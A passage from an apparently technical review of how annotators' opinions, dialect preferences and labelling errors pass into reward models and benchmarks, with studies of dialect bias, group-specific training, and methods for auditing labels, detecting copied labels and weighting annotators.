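A reward model learns from ratings like these, so it could pick up the raters' opinions and dialect along with their sense of quality. Researchers have tested for this by giving survey questions to trained reward models and by comparing the models' scores for the same text in two dialects. Other experiments change who supplies the preferences and compare the resulting models, which better tests whether the raters are responsible.

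### Turning rewards into opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured how closely seven public reward models match the opinions of different groups. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a survey question as if it were a chatbot's response. Elle then converted the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of an answer = exp(its reward) / sum of exp(reward) over all the answers

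With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a group of people, the corresponding shares are the proportions who chose each answer. The fit between a reward model and a group is

fit = 1 − (distance between the two sets of shares / largest possible distance)

averaged over all the questions, so that 1 is a perfect match. Elle used 493 questions from American opinion polls, with answers from 60 demographic groups, and the conversations in PRISM.

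Fit depended most on the choice of reward model. On PRISM, the fit with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for one built on Pythia 7B. But the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order. On the opinion polls, the rank correlation between two models' orderings averaged 0.67. It was highest for income groups (0.91) and close to zero for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). People from the American South with less formal education had the best fit, and people with strong political views had among the worst.

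Elle also tried three ways of telling the reward models which group to answer for. These had little effect, and most models matched a group better without the instruction.

These fits are hard to interpret because they depend on how far apart a model's rewards are, as well as on which answers it scores highest. Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose the four answers on a scale from "very good" to "very bad". The table shows the fit for three invented reward models, using the distance that Elle used for ordered answers.

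| Reward model | Rewards | Shares (%) | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order as the public, large gaps | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 86, 12, 2, 0 | 0.72 |
| All answers equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.83 |
| Opposite order, small gaps | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 21, 24, 26, 29 | 0.79 |

The only model that ranks the answers as the public does has the worst fit. A chatbot trained on its rewards would give the most popular answer, while the third model's rewards would push the chatbot towards the least popular one. So a reward model with a fit of 0.930 doesn't necessarily have more representative opinions than one with a fit of 0.732.

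Reward models could also rank the groups in the same order because they score the answers almost equally. A model that scores all four answers equally has a fit of 0.93 with a group that splits 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, but only 0.65 with one that splits 70, 20, 5 and 5 percent. It will therefore fit best with groups whose members disagree and worst with groups that mostly give the same extreme answer. That would explain the poor fit with people who hold strong political views. Researchers could test this by calculating how a model with equal rewards would rank the groups and how much of the observed order that ranking leaves unexplained.

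Even if the order reflects opinions, Elle had no data linking it to the people who labelled the training data. One of the seven models, Starling, learned from a language model's preferences, so the seven probably didn't all get similar opinions from the same pool of human raters. The models could instead have picked them up from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

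### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this explanation by training reward models on the same preferences but starting from different language models. They had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a response to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier test, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had given its highest scores to variants of "love", while one built on Meta's Llama had given them to variants of "freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

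The team first compared ten public reward models, using 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two kinds. "Agency" words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as it should if the models treat these words as good things. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave the words, even before training on instructions.

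In the controlled experiment, the team trained small Llama and Gemma models on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap between them narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. Tests with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source suggested that closing the gap takes roughly 100,000 or more. Even then, a gap remained between Qwen-based models and the other two. HelpSteer3-Preference has fewer than 50,000 comparisons.

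So some of a reward model's apparent values come from pretraining rather than the annotators. But the preference data also had an effect, because training on the same comparisons brought the Llama and Gemma models closer together. The experiment did not vary or describe the annotators, so it can't show whose values the models were moving towards. It also tested only one-word responses, and a bias towards "freedom" may have little effect on how a model scores a page of advice.

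### Two studies of dialect

Dialect is a style feature, so a reward model that measured only content would score a text the same in any dialect. Two studies have tested this with mainstream American English and African American Language (also called African American Vernacular English), which has its own grammar and pronunciation.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used 1,843 items from RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They translated the prompts and responses into African American Language with a program that applies ten rules of grammar and ten of pronunciation. On average, 17 reward models scored the better response higher on 78 per cent of the original items and 74 per cent of the translated ones. All 17 models did worse on the translations, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

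In one item, someone asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. With the mainstream wording, one reward model scored a refusal higher than a reply that gave a PIN. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the responses were translated as well, the model scored the reply with the PIN higher.

Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 models gave higher rewards to mainstream English responses than to their African American Language translations. This was true even when the prompt was in African American Language, where the effect sizes were between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations. A chatbot trained on these rewards would learn to answer in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

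The translations may have caused part of the problem. In earlier work, speakers of the dialect rated the results of the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A reward model may give such text a lower score because it is awkward rather than because it is in the dialect. Mire and colleagues also compared the rewards for 2,365 texts written or spoken by people, mostly tweets, with the rewards for mainstream versions that people had written. On these, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear difference. The texts had no prompts and looked nothing like chatbot responses, so the rewards may not mean much. Still, the strong preference for mainstream English appeared only in the machine-translated material.

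Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten other reward models each reasoning problem in both dialects, with the same answer. Averaged over the ten models, rewards were higher with mainstream wording for algorithm problems (by 0.43), but higher with African American Language for logic (by 0.08) and planning (by 0.14). There was no clear difference for mathematics. All these effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations. Further training could also reverse the direction. In one group of models from the same developer, the average gap changed from 0.41 in favour of mainstream English to 0.19 in favour of African American Language when the reward model started from an instruction-tuned version of Llama.

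When Elle scored single words and word fragments without context, those found only in the dialect texts received higher rewards than those found only in the mainstream texts. So the reward models don't simply penalise dialect words wherever they appear.

| | Mire and colleagues | Elle |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 17 | 10 |
| Main material | Chatbot prompts and responses, translated by rules | Reasoning problems with fixed answers |
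| Where the dialect changes | Prompt, response or both | Prompt only |
| Other material | Human-written texts without prompts | Single words and fragments |
| Main result | Lower accuracy and lower rewards for African American Language | Small gaps whose direction varies |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because changing the dialect of the prompt has different consequences from changing the dialect of the response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt makes no difference in training, so that amount can vary arbitrarily between wordings of the prompt. Elle's gaps include this amount, which makes their changes of direction less surprising. The amount would affect a trained chatbot only if developers compared rewards across prompts, for example by keeping every response above a certain score.

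Tests that swap the race or gender in a prompt have the same limitation. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the same response higher when the prompt referred to a white or male person. The paper also reports that the model favoured responses written for the version of the prompt it was scoring. This second effect has clearer consequences for training, because a chatbot trained on these rewards would learn to tailor its answers to the person's race or gender.

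Mire and colleagues compare two responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training, so their study gives the better evidence that training would discourage African American Language. But we don't know how much of the effect would remain with natural, human-written responses. Both studies show that reward models' scores change with dialect even when the meaning is meant to stay the same, but neither gives evidence of a fixed penalty on all text in the dialect.

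Neither study shows that annotators disliked African American Language. Mire and colleagues found little of it in the preference datasets, so most annotators may never have had the chance to choose or reject it. The reward models could instead be unreliable on text that is rare in their training data.

The drop in accuracy is a fault if the same response is better in both dialects, as with the iPhone PIN. The choice of dialect for a chatbot's answers is a matter of taste. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used mainstream English more trustworthy than one that used their dialect, so rewarding mainstream responses may sometimes match what these users want.

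### Training on one group's ratings

Researchers must change the annotators and keep the rest of the training the same to show that annotators' preferences shape a model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, judging qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness on a five-point scale. The team then used DPO to train separate copies of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

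| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White people instead of Black people | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant when pooled across the seven models, but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. The effects were also narrow. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness from those trained on men's.

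A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' responses, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85 per cent of the time. Relying on its scores makes the differences in emotional awareness hard to interpret, because the groups had already disagreed about emotional awareness when they rated the original responses, with conservatives and Black participants giving higher ratings. A model trained on conservatives' ratings may produce responses that conservatives consider emotionally aware and still get a lower score, if GPT-4o-mini's ratings are closer to those of liberals. Ali and colleagues could have tested this by asking conservatives and liberals to rate responses from the models trained on each group's ratings.

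The groups' ratings also covered partly different responses. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three ratings, so a response rated by two women and a liberal man, for instance, might have no rating from a conservative. Repeating the training with seven language models doesn't remove this problem, because all seven learned from the same sets of ratings. If models trained on two random sets of raters differed by 0.03 or 0.04, the effect of the groups would look much less certain.

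Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found a larger effect when they changed the whole mix of raters. They drew a panel of 145 PRISM participants that resembled American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the panel's preferences and another on everyone's. GPT-5.2 ranked the copies' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The panel's model beat the other 61.8 per cent of the time.

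Representation may not account for most of this advantage. The team also trained a model on everyone's preferences, weighting each person by their chance of selection for a panel. They prove that this gives the same training objective, on average, as drawing panels at random, yet the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0 per cent of the time. The panel model's larger gain could come from the particular 145 people drawn, since the team trained on only one panel. It could also come from repetition, because all the models trained for the same number of steps and so the panel model trained on its smaller set of comparisons many more times.

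Sana and colleagues checked for this by stopping training earlier, so that the panel's model had changed no more than the others. The ranking stayed the same, which counts against repetition as the main cause. But a third model, trained on a smaller subset that PRISM's creators picked to represent the United States, also did better than the weighted one. Training on random groups of 145 would show whether the panel's demographic balance explains its model's better result.

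### Neutral conversations from four countries

When people choose between everyday responses, they might also pass on their opinions about unrelated subjects to the model. If American and British users prefer different ways of explaining a recipe, a model trained on American choices might express Americans' political views. This could happen if the model had learned during pretraining to associate the American style with American opinions.

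Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to favour sports teams from the American coasts and another to favour teams from the South. Both models' political answers moved well away from those of the original model, but usually in similar ways, and the Southern version did not become clearly more conservative than the coastal one. Narrow training can therefore change a model's unrelated opinions without giving it the opinions of the group whose preferences it learned.

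Researchers at Stanford University tested the idea with human preferences. They took conversations from PRISM in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversies, and picked about 600 pairs of responses rated by people in each of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on each country's pairs.

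The team compared the style of 150 texts from the US-trained model with that of 140 from the UK-trained one on 22 features, such as length and punctuation. Three features differed reliably, all by small amounts. The US-trained model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the UK-trained one used more question marks. With 22 features, about one such difference would be expected by chance.

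A classifier using all 22 features identified which model had written a text with 52.67 ± 9.57 per cent accuracy, about the same as always guessing the US-trained model (51.7 per cent).

The researchers then gave the models up to 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of people in each country. They calculated each model's "own-country advantage", its similarity to its raters' country minus its average similarity to the other three. None of the four advantages was reliably different from zero. The last column of the table shows the advantage each model would have if the training had made no difference. It assumes that every model has a similarity of 0.74 to the United States and the United Kingdom, 0.71 to Mexico and 0.70 to Chile, close to the levels the team reported.

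| Raters' country | Reported advantage | Advantage if all four models were identical |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 | +0.023 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 | +0.023 |
| Mexico | −0.016 | −0.017 |
| Chile | −0.033 | −0.030 |

The reported figures are almost exactly what four identical models would produce. The positive values for the United States and the United Kingdom only mean that all the models gave answers more like those of Americans and Britons, regardless of who rated their training data. That tendency probably comes from pretraining.

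This is still weak evidence that national opinions don't pass into models, because the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. If all 600 pairs offered a choice between a response with some feature, such as a numbered list, and one without it, the share of people in one country who prefer the feature would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The difference between two countries would have a standard error of about 3, so a gap in taste of less than 6 points would be hard to tell from chance even in the training data. In practice, only some of the pairs would differ in a given feature, and one person supplied several pairs, so the gap would have to be larger to be detectable.

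The amount of training was also small compared with what it takes to shift a model's existing values. Christian and colleagues' smallest training set had 13,000 comparisons, more than 20 times as many, and differences from pretraining were still clear afterwards. They trained reward models, so their result is only a rough guide here.

The model may also be too small for this test. With half a billion parameters, it may have only a faint association between a country's style and its politics, or may be unable to answer the survey questions consistently. In either case, the test would show no change in its opinions, even if a larger model trained on the same pairs would change. The researchers could have checked this by training the same model on openly political conversations from each country. If its answers still did not move towards the raters' opinions, the test would have been too weak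 to detect the subtler effect of style.

### From annotators to trained models

Ali and colleagues provide the best evidence that annotators' preferences reach a trained model. Their models shifted slightly on the qualities that people had rated. No experiment here shows that a model trained on a group's ratings also picks up the group's other opinions.

Christian and colleagues show that preference data change a reward model, and Wang and colleagues' work on HelpSteer3-Preference shows that changing the reward model changes the resulting chatbot. But none of these experiments trained two reward models on different groups' judgements of the same responses. Ali, Sana and their colleagues used DPO, so they trained no reward models. The studies of opinions and dialect used reward models that had already been trained, and the researchers didn't know who had labelled the data.

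MultiPref already has the labels for such an experiment, since crowdworkers and experts judged the same comparisons. Researchers could train one reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same language model, and test both on the same survey questions and dialect texts. They would also need to train pairs of reward models on labels from randomly mixed groups, to measure how much two reward models differ when their annotators do not differ systematically.

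## Tests that tell imitation from correctness

An agreement score alone can't show whether a system was right or merely resembled the annotators. The tests below help separate the two on a single benchmark. Each requires more data than the score does, and each can give a result that looks like imitation but has another cause.

| Test | Data needed | Result that suggests imitation | What else could produce it |
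|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling by a second pool | New labels on random items, from a second pool and from new members of the original pool | The system agrees more with the original pool's new labels than with the second pool's | The second pool is less careful or reads the instructions differently |
| Unseen annotators | Who wrote or labelled each item, and the means to retrain the system | Accuracy falls on held-out annotators and recovers when some of their items join the training set | Their items cover unfamiliar subjects |
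| Style-only baseline | Measurements of length, layout and wording, without the content | A simple classifier predicts the labels, and the system does much worse where that classifier fails | Style carries real information about quality, or those items are harder |
| Matched rewrites | Pairs of texts with the same content in different styles | The mark changes with the style | The rewrite changed the meaning or reads awkwardly |
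| Repeated items | Second labels from the same annotators, some weeks later | The system matches the labels more often than the annotators' consistency allows | The annotators were less careful the second time |

### Relabelling with a control

Suppose a system scores 90 per cent against the published labels, 84 per cent against new labels from the same kind of annotator, and 78 per cent against labels from a second pool of annotators. The fall from 90 to 84 may have occurred because the system saw the published labels in training, or because the developers dropped items on which the original annotators disagreed. Only the remaining six points can reflect a difference between the pools. *Whose Gold?* compared experts with crowdworkers but did not use new labels from the original kind of annotator as a control.

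The second pool might also make more random mistakes, which would lower any system's score. An auditor can check this by hiring two panels from each pool and measuring how often panels from the same pool agree. If both pools are equally consistent, random mistakes probably don't explain a lower score against the second pool's labels.

A few hundred items are usually enough. If the system matches only one of the two pools' labels on 100 of 500 items, the difference between its two scores has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

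### Annotators' habits, style and consistency

Testing a model on examples from annotators left out of its training data, as Geva and colleagues did, reveals the habits of individual annotators but not habits shared by the whole pool. A baseline that uses only style can detect shared habits and traces left by whoever assembled the data.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited 400,000 scanned pages that systems must sort into 16 types, such as letter, memo and invoice. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and 92 per cent carry an identification code stamped on for the litigation. A classifier given only features of these codes got 69 per cent of the labels right, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. After the researchers erased the codes, the accuracy of Donut, a public model trained on the collection, fell from 95.2 to 84.2 per cent.

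Erasing part of a page could make it harder for any system to classify, so Larson and Leach also tested six systems that hadn't been trained on the collection. Five did slightly better without the codes. Erasing the codes lowered the trained image models' scores by 12 to 18 points on pages that fitted no category, fitted several or left the reviewers unsure, but by only 2 to 4 points on other pages. These models had relied on the codes mainly where the label was doubtful, and the codes had helped them reproduce labels that the page's content didn't support.

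Matched rewrites need a control too, because any rewriting may change a mark. Whoever rewrites the texts should also paraphrase each one in its original style, and readers who don't know the purpose should confirm that the content is the same. Including wrong answers also helps, because if a confident tone raises the marks of right and wrong answers equally, the scorer is rewarding the tone.

Having annotators label the same items twice lets an auditor estimate the highest score any system could get by predicting their labels. Suppose annotators repeat their answers to yes-or-no questions 82 per cent of the time. We would expect this if each person departed from their usual answer one time in ten, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A system that always predicted the usual answer would then match 90 per cent of individual labels. If the lapses were concentrated on a few difficult items, the same rate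 of agreement would imply a lower ceiling. A score of 96 per cent would therefore suggest that the system had already seen the labels. Annotators who remember their first answers will look too consistent, so the second round should come weeks later. If the benchmark uses majority votes, the auditor has to repeat the whole vote.

### Finding the wrong labels

When questions have true answers, the most direct test is to find the wrong reference labels and count how many the system repeats. Adjudicators have to identify those labels, and the result depends heavily on which items they see.

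Checking only the items on which the system and the label disagree misses the errors they share. For example, a yes-or-no test might have 1,000 items, 100 of them wrongly labelled. If a system repeats 80 of the wrong labels and answers 45 of the 900 correctly labelled items wrongly, it disagrees with the labels on 20 + 45 = 65 items. Adjudicators who check those 65 will find 20 wrong labels and miss the other 80, which suggests a label error rate of 2 per cent instead of 10. Correcting the 20 labels then raises the system's score from 93.5 to 95.5 per cent, further from its true accuracy of 87.5 per cent.

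*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used four language models to find labels that might be wrong. The models jointly labelled 640 items from four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with its source. Two experts rechecked the items on which the models' joint answer differed from the label, and the rest kept their original labels. Between 6 and 21 per cent of each dataset's labels turned out to be wrong. These rates are minimums, because the other items were not rechecked. Under the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first among nine systems. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on other items from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth, as we would expect if it had learned the annotators' mistakes. But the new ranking may favour GPT-4, because it was one of the four models used to choose the items, and every correction changed a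 label to their joint answer.

Software that searches for suspicious labels has the same weakness if it relies on a model trained on those labels. Larson and Leach had seven volunteers review every page in their collection over about two years and found that 10.5 per cent of the labels were wrong. On the test pages, the review found 11.8 per cent of the labels wrong or doubtful, while a standard detection method estimated an error rate of 2 to 6 per cent. The method caught at most 23 per cent of the wrong labels.

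Checking the items that many systems miss is an efficient but incomplete way to find wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found wrong labels on 61 per cent of the ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, compared with 11 per cent of all the images. But the images that all 66 missed account for only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels.

A random sample that includes agreements avoids the problem. An earlier sample of 16,000 pages from Larson and Leach's collection gave an error rate of 8.1 per cent, reasonably close to the 9.0 per cent that the full review found using the same definition.

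Adjudicators should not see the published label, the system's answer or the reason for choosing the item. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows that suggestions can greatly affect the labels people choose. Llama's average F1 score was 0.44 against the majority labels of people who had worked unaided, but 0.79 against the majority labels of people who had reviewed Llama's suggestions.

At least two adjudicators should judge each item independently, with access to any evidence that could settle it, and record their verdicts before discussing them. Nahum and colleagues' experts agreed on 76 per cent of items before discussion and 93 per cent afterwards. Reporting only the second figure would hide how many cases were difficult.

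The adjudicators also need the option to mark an item as having no correct label, or several. About half of the errors in Larson and Leach's collection were pages that fitted none of the 16 categories. A system cannot answer correctly on such a page, so an auditor should leave it out when counting repeated mistakes.

Researchers often discard items with wrong labels, although this test depends on them. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared judge models with human marking on 200 questions from reading tests, but set aside 39 because the reference answer was wrong. On the rest, the best judge's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.85 on average, compared with 0.22 for exact matching. The judge could see the reference answers, so the 39 discarded questions could have shown whether it passes a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference.

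### How many items to check

The quantity to estimate is the share of wrong labels that the system repeats, which is *v* in the score formula. For a 95 per cent margin of error of 10 points, the number of wrong labels needed is at most

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

To find about 96 wrong labels, adjudicators would have to check about 960 random items if 10 per cent of labels are wrong, and about 2,900 if 3.3 per cent are.

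For a single system, an auditor can make fewer checks by examining every disagreement but only a random sample of the agreements. In the example above, the auditor could check all 65 disagreements and 300 of the 935 agreements, a total of 365 checks. About 26 of those 300 agreements would have wrong labels, which scales up to about 80 of the 935, with a margin of error of 24. Another 20 wrong labels are among the disagreements, so the system repeats between about 74 and 84 per cent of all the wrong labels. The adjudicators should receive the disagreements and agreements mixed together.

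A high rate of repeating annotators' errors may only mean that the same items confuse both annotators and systems, so it needs a comparison. On 1,166 test pages that Larson and Leach relabelled, the document model LayoutLMv3 gave the old label 75.8 per cent of the time and the corrected one 15.7 per cent. A simple classifier based on word counts gave the old label 56.8 per cent of the time and the corrected one 34.6 per cent. LayoutLMv3 erred on under 3 per cent of the pages with correct labels, so ordinary mistakes can't account for its result.

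The errors in the original labels had a pattern that a model could learn. Of the pages that reviewers moved out of the "letter" category, 84 per cent were memos. When the researchers retrained LayoutLMv3 on corrected labels, its accuracy on the corrected test rose from 94.6 to 97.5 per cent, which is good evidence that it had learned many of its mistakes from the training labels. Some of those mistakes may be defensible, however, because the line between letters and memos is often unclear.

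### How relabelling moved scores and rankings

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8 per cent of a 498-item subset of BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. Jin and Zhu then corrected a random sample of 100 items from the larger development set and reran 16 systems on them. The table compares the results with those of other relabelled benchmarks.

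| Benchmark | Source | Change in scores | Change in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, 100 items | Jin and Zhu | −7 to +31 per cent of the original score | Up to nine places among 16 systems |
| RVL-CDIP | Larson and Leach | −0.3 to +2.2 points for trained systems, +2.9 to +6.4 for untrained ones | A linear classifier rose from fifth to second of 15 trained systems |
| Word senses | *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* | +6.5 to +10.2 points for language models, about +3 for most older systems | SANDWiCH, a specialist system, fell from first to sixth of 11 |
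| ImageNet-Hard, ImageNet images only | *Hard or Mislabeled?* | 1.0 point for the best model | Up to two places within the top ten |

On RVL-CDIP, Donut and LayoutLMv3 were the only trained systems that lost points when the labels were corrected, and they had scored highest on the original labels. This is the clearest sign of imitation in the table. Scores on ImageNet-Hard changed little, even though 32 per cent of these images had no correct answer among those the benchmark accepted, because corrections took marks away as well as adding them.

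The small sample alone does not explain how much the ranking on BIRD changed after correction. With the original labels, the ranking on those 100 items had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the same 100 items after correction. However, the team also corrected unclear questions and their hints, so the systems were answering a somewhat different test. For example, one BIRD question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query and hint both include kindergarten, so a system that followed the hint would be marked correct under the original label.

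The word-sense labels went through two rounds of correction, and in the second, versions of GPT-5.5 chose the items that experts reviewed. GPT-5.5 gained 3.8 points in that round, but this selection doesn't explain the whole gain, because Claude and Gemini models, which had no part in it, gained 3.3 and 2.8. Experts would need to check a random sample of the other 4,554 items to find errors that all these models share.

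Corrected labels can also be wrong. Two teams have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that one team found 11.1 per cent of the original labels wrong and the other found 15.7 per cent wrong. The teams agreed on whether the original label was right for 86 per cent of images. These figures imply that both teams rejected the label on only about 6 per cent of images, and their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was about 0.4.

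### Spotting labels copied from a model

An auditor may also want to know whether annotators copied their labels from a language model. Copying is hard to detect when the label is a choice between two responses, because the choice has no writing style to analyse and questions of taste have no true answer to check it against. *Peer prediction* methods score people by how their answers relate to other people's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) adapted one to detect copying in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*.

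The auditor first has a language model label the same items, then compares annotators only within groups of items to which the model gave the same label. For two possible labels, an annotator's score is, in essence,

agreement with a peer on the same item − agreement with that peer on different items

Suppose the model prefers response A in a group of comparisons, honest annotators choose A 70 per cent of the time, and two honest annotators agree on 70 per cent of the comparisons. If we match one annotator's answer on one comparison with the other's answer on a different one, they agree 58 per cent of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Subtracting this from their 70 per cent agreement gives an honest annotator a score of 0.12. Someone who copies the model always answers A, and so also agrees with an honest annotator on 70 per cent of the comparisons. Simple agreement would therefore not distinguish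 the copier from an honest annotator. But the copier's agreement is also 70 per cent when the answers come from different comparisons, so the copier scores zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on labels for social media comments and on the preferences in MultiPref. They replaced some of the real annotators with simulated ones that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen real annotator a higher score than a randomly chosen simulated one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

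| Task | Simple agreement | Same-item minus different-item agreement | The same, within groups set by the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Adding the model's labels made little difference on the social media comments but a large one on preferences. The conditions were favourable because the auditor and the copiers both used GPT-4. If the auditor doesn't know which model people used, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score with each likely model and keeping the lowest. The method also assumes lazy copying, so a person who forms a judgement and then blends it with the model's answer could escape detection.

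Honest people with unusual tastes can also get low scores, because they agree with their peers no more on the same comparison than on different ones. Removing them would make the pool less representative, so a low score is a better reason to investigate a labeler than to remove one. The score also doesn't show whether the labels are correct, since a copied label may be right.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models' answers. An answer earns credit if it helps another model predict what the other participants answered. If all the participants share a mistake, an answer that repeats it can also earn credit.

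### When the adjudicators share the mistake

None of these comparisons can expose an error that the adjudicators share with the original annotators. RVL-CDIP came without definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach inferred them from the pages. The collection labels many press releases "presentation", and their criteria accept that label. If whoever first indexed the documents chose it by mistake, the review has confirmed the mistake, and a system that repeats it is still scored as correct. Adding reviewers who use the same criteria would only make the label look more reliable. In the vault and diamond example, having more people watch the same doctored video would not reveal the theft, but opening the vault would.

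Some answers can be checked without relying on anyone's belief about what is correct. A proof checker can establish that a mathematical result follows from its assumptions, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. Running a program shows whether it works on the cases tested.

The code that runs such a check can be faulty. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a test of AI agents in which the automatic check read the state produced by the reference solution. The check passed 94.3 per cent of 4,320 attempts, but only 65.5 per cent passed after the researchers corrected it. Each agent lost between 24.0 and 33.6 points, so the error also distorted comparisons between agents.

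Later events can show whether a forecast was correct, and a biopsy can do the same for many diagnoses. But doctors don't take biopsies from everyone, and the patients they select may differ from the rest, so an auditor should check how the cases with known outcomes were chosen. For questions of taste, no later event can show that a preference was wrong, so the only check on the annotators is to ask a fair sample of the target population.

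## Ways to correct the labels, the score or the reward model

Developers can correct for annotators' errors and tastes when they merge labels, decide how much each group counts, calculate a score, or train a reward model. Each correction works on one kind of bias and can leave another untouched or make it worse.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Majority vote counts a careless annotator as heavily as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate who is careful without an answer key. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each annotator confuses one category with another. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

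In the simplest yes-or-no case, an annotator who is right with probability *p* gets a vote of weight ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, which is enough to outvote five annotators who are right 60 per cent of the time and get 0.4 each.

Dawid–Skene needs several labels for each item. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this by estimating reliability while they train the model. They assume that

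P(annotator gives label *y*) = β × P(model predicts *y*) + (1 − β) / *K*

where *K* is the number of possible labels and β is the annotator's reliability, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model and every β together. If β falls to 0, the formula gives 1/*K* whatever the model predicts, so that person's labels stop influencing it.

The team tested this on four datasets labeled by real crowdworkers or trained raters. The table shows the accuracy of a small language model (250 million parameters) after training on every annotator's labels, merged or weighted in different ways.

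| Dataset | Unmerged labels | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Toxicity | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Emotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

These gains are probably larger than most developers would see, because the team filled each pool with the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels and left out everyone in between. The emotion labels came from trained raters of similar quality, so REALM had no differences in quality to use. "Reliable" here also means agreeing with the benchmark's own answers, so some of the people whose toxicity labels REALM discounts may just have a different threshold for toxicity.

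### When most of the pool shares a belief

Dawid–Skene infers annotators' reliability from how much they agree, so it can label a shared error as correct. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated one annotator who was right 90 per cent of the time and two who were right 10 per cent of the time. Their physical commonsense test had two options per question, so the two bad annotators usually chose the same wrong answer, and a majority vote of the three would be right only 17 per cent of the time. Training on Dawid–Skene's labels gave 35.1 per cent accuracy, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

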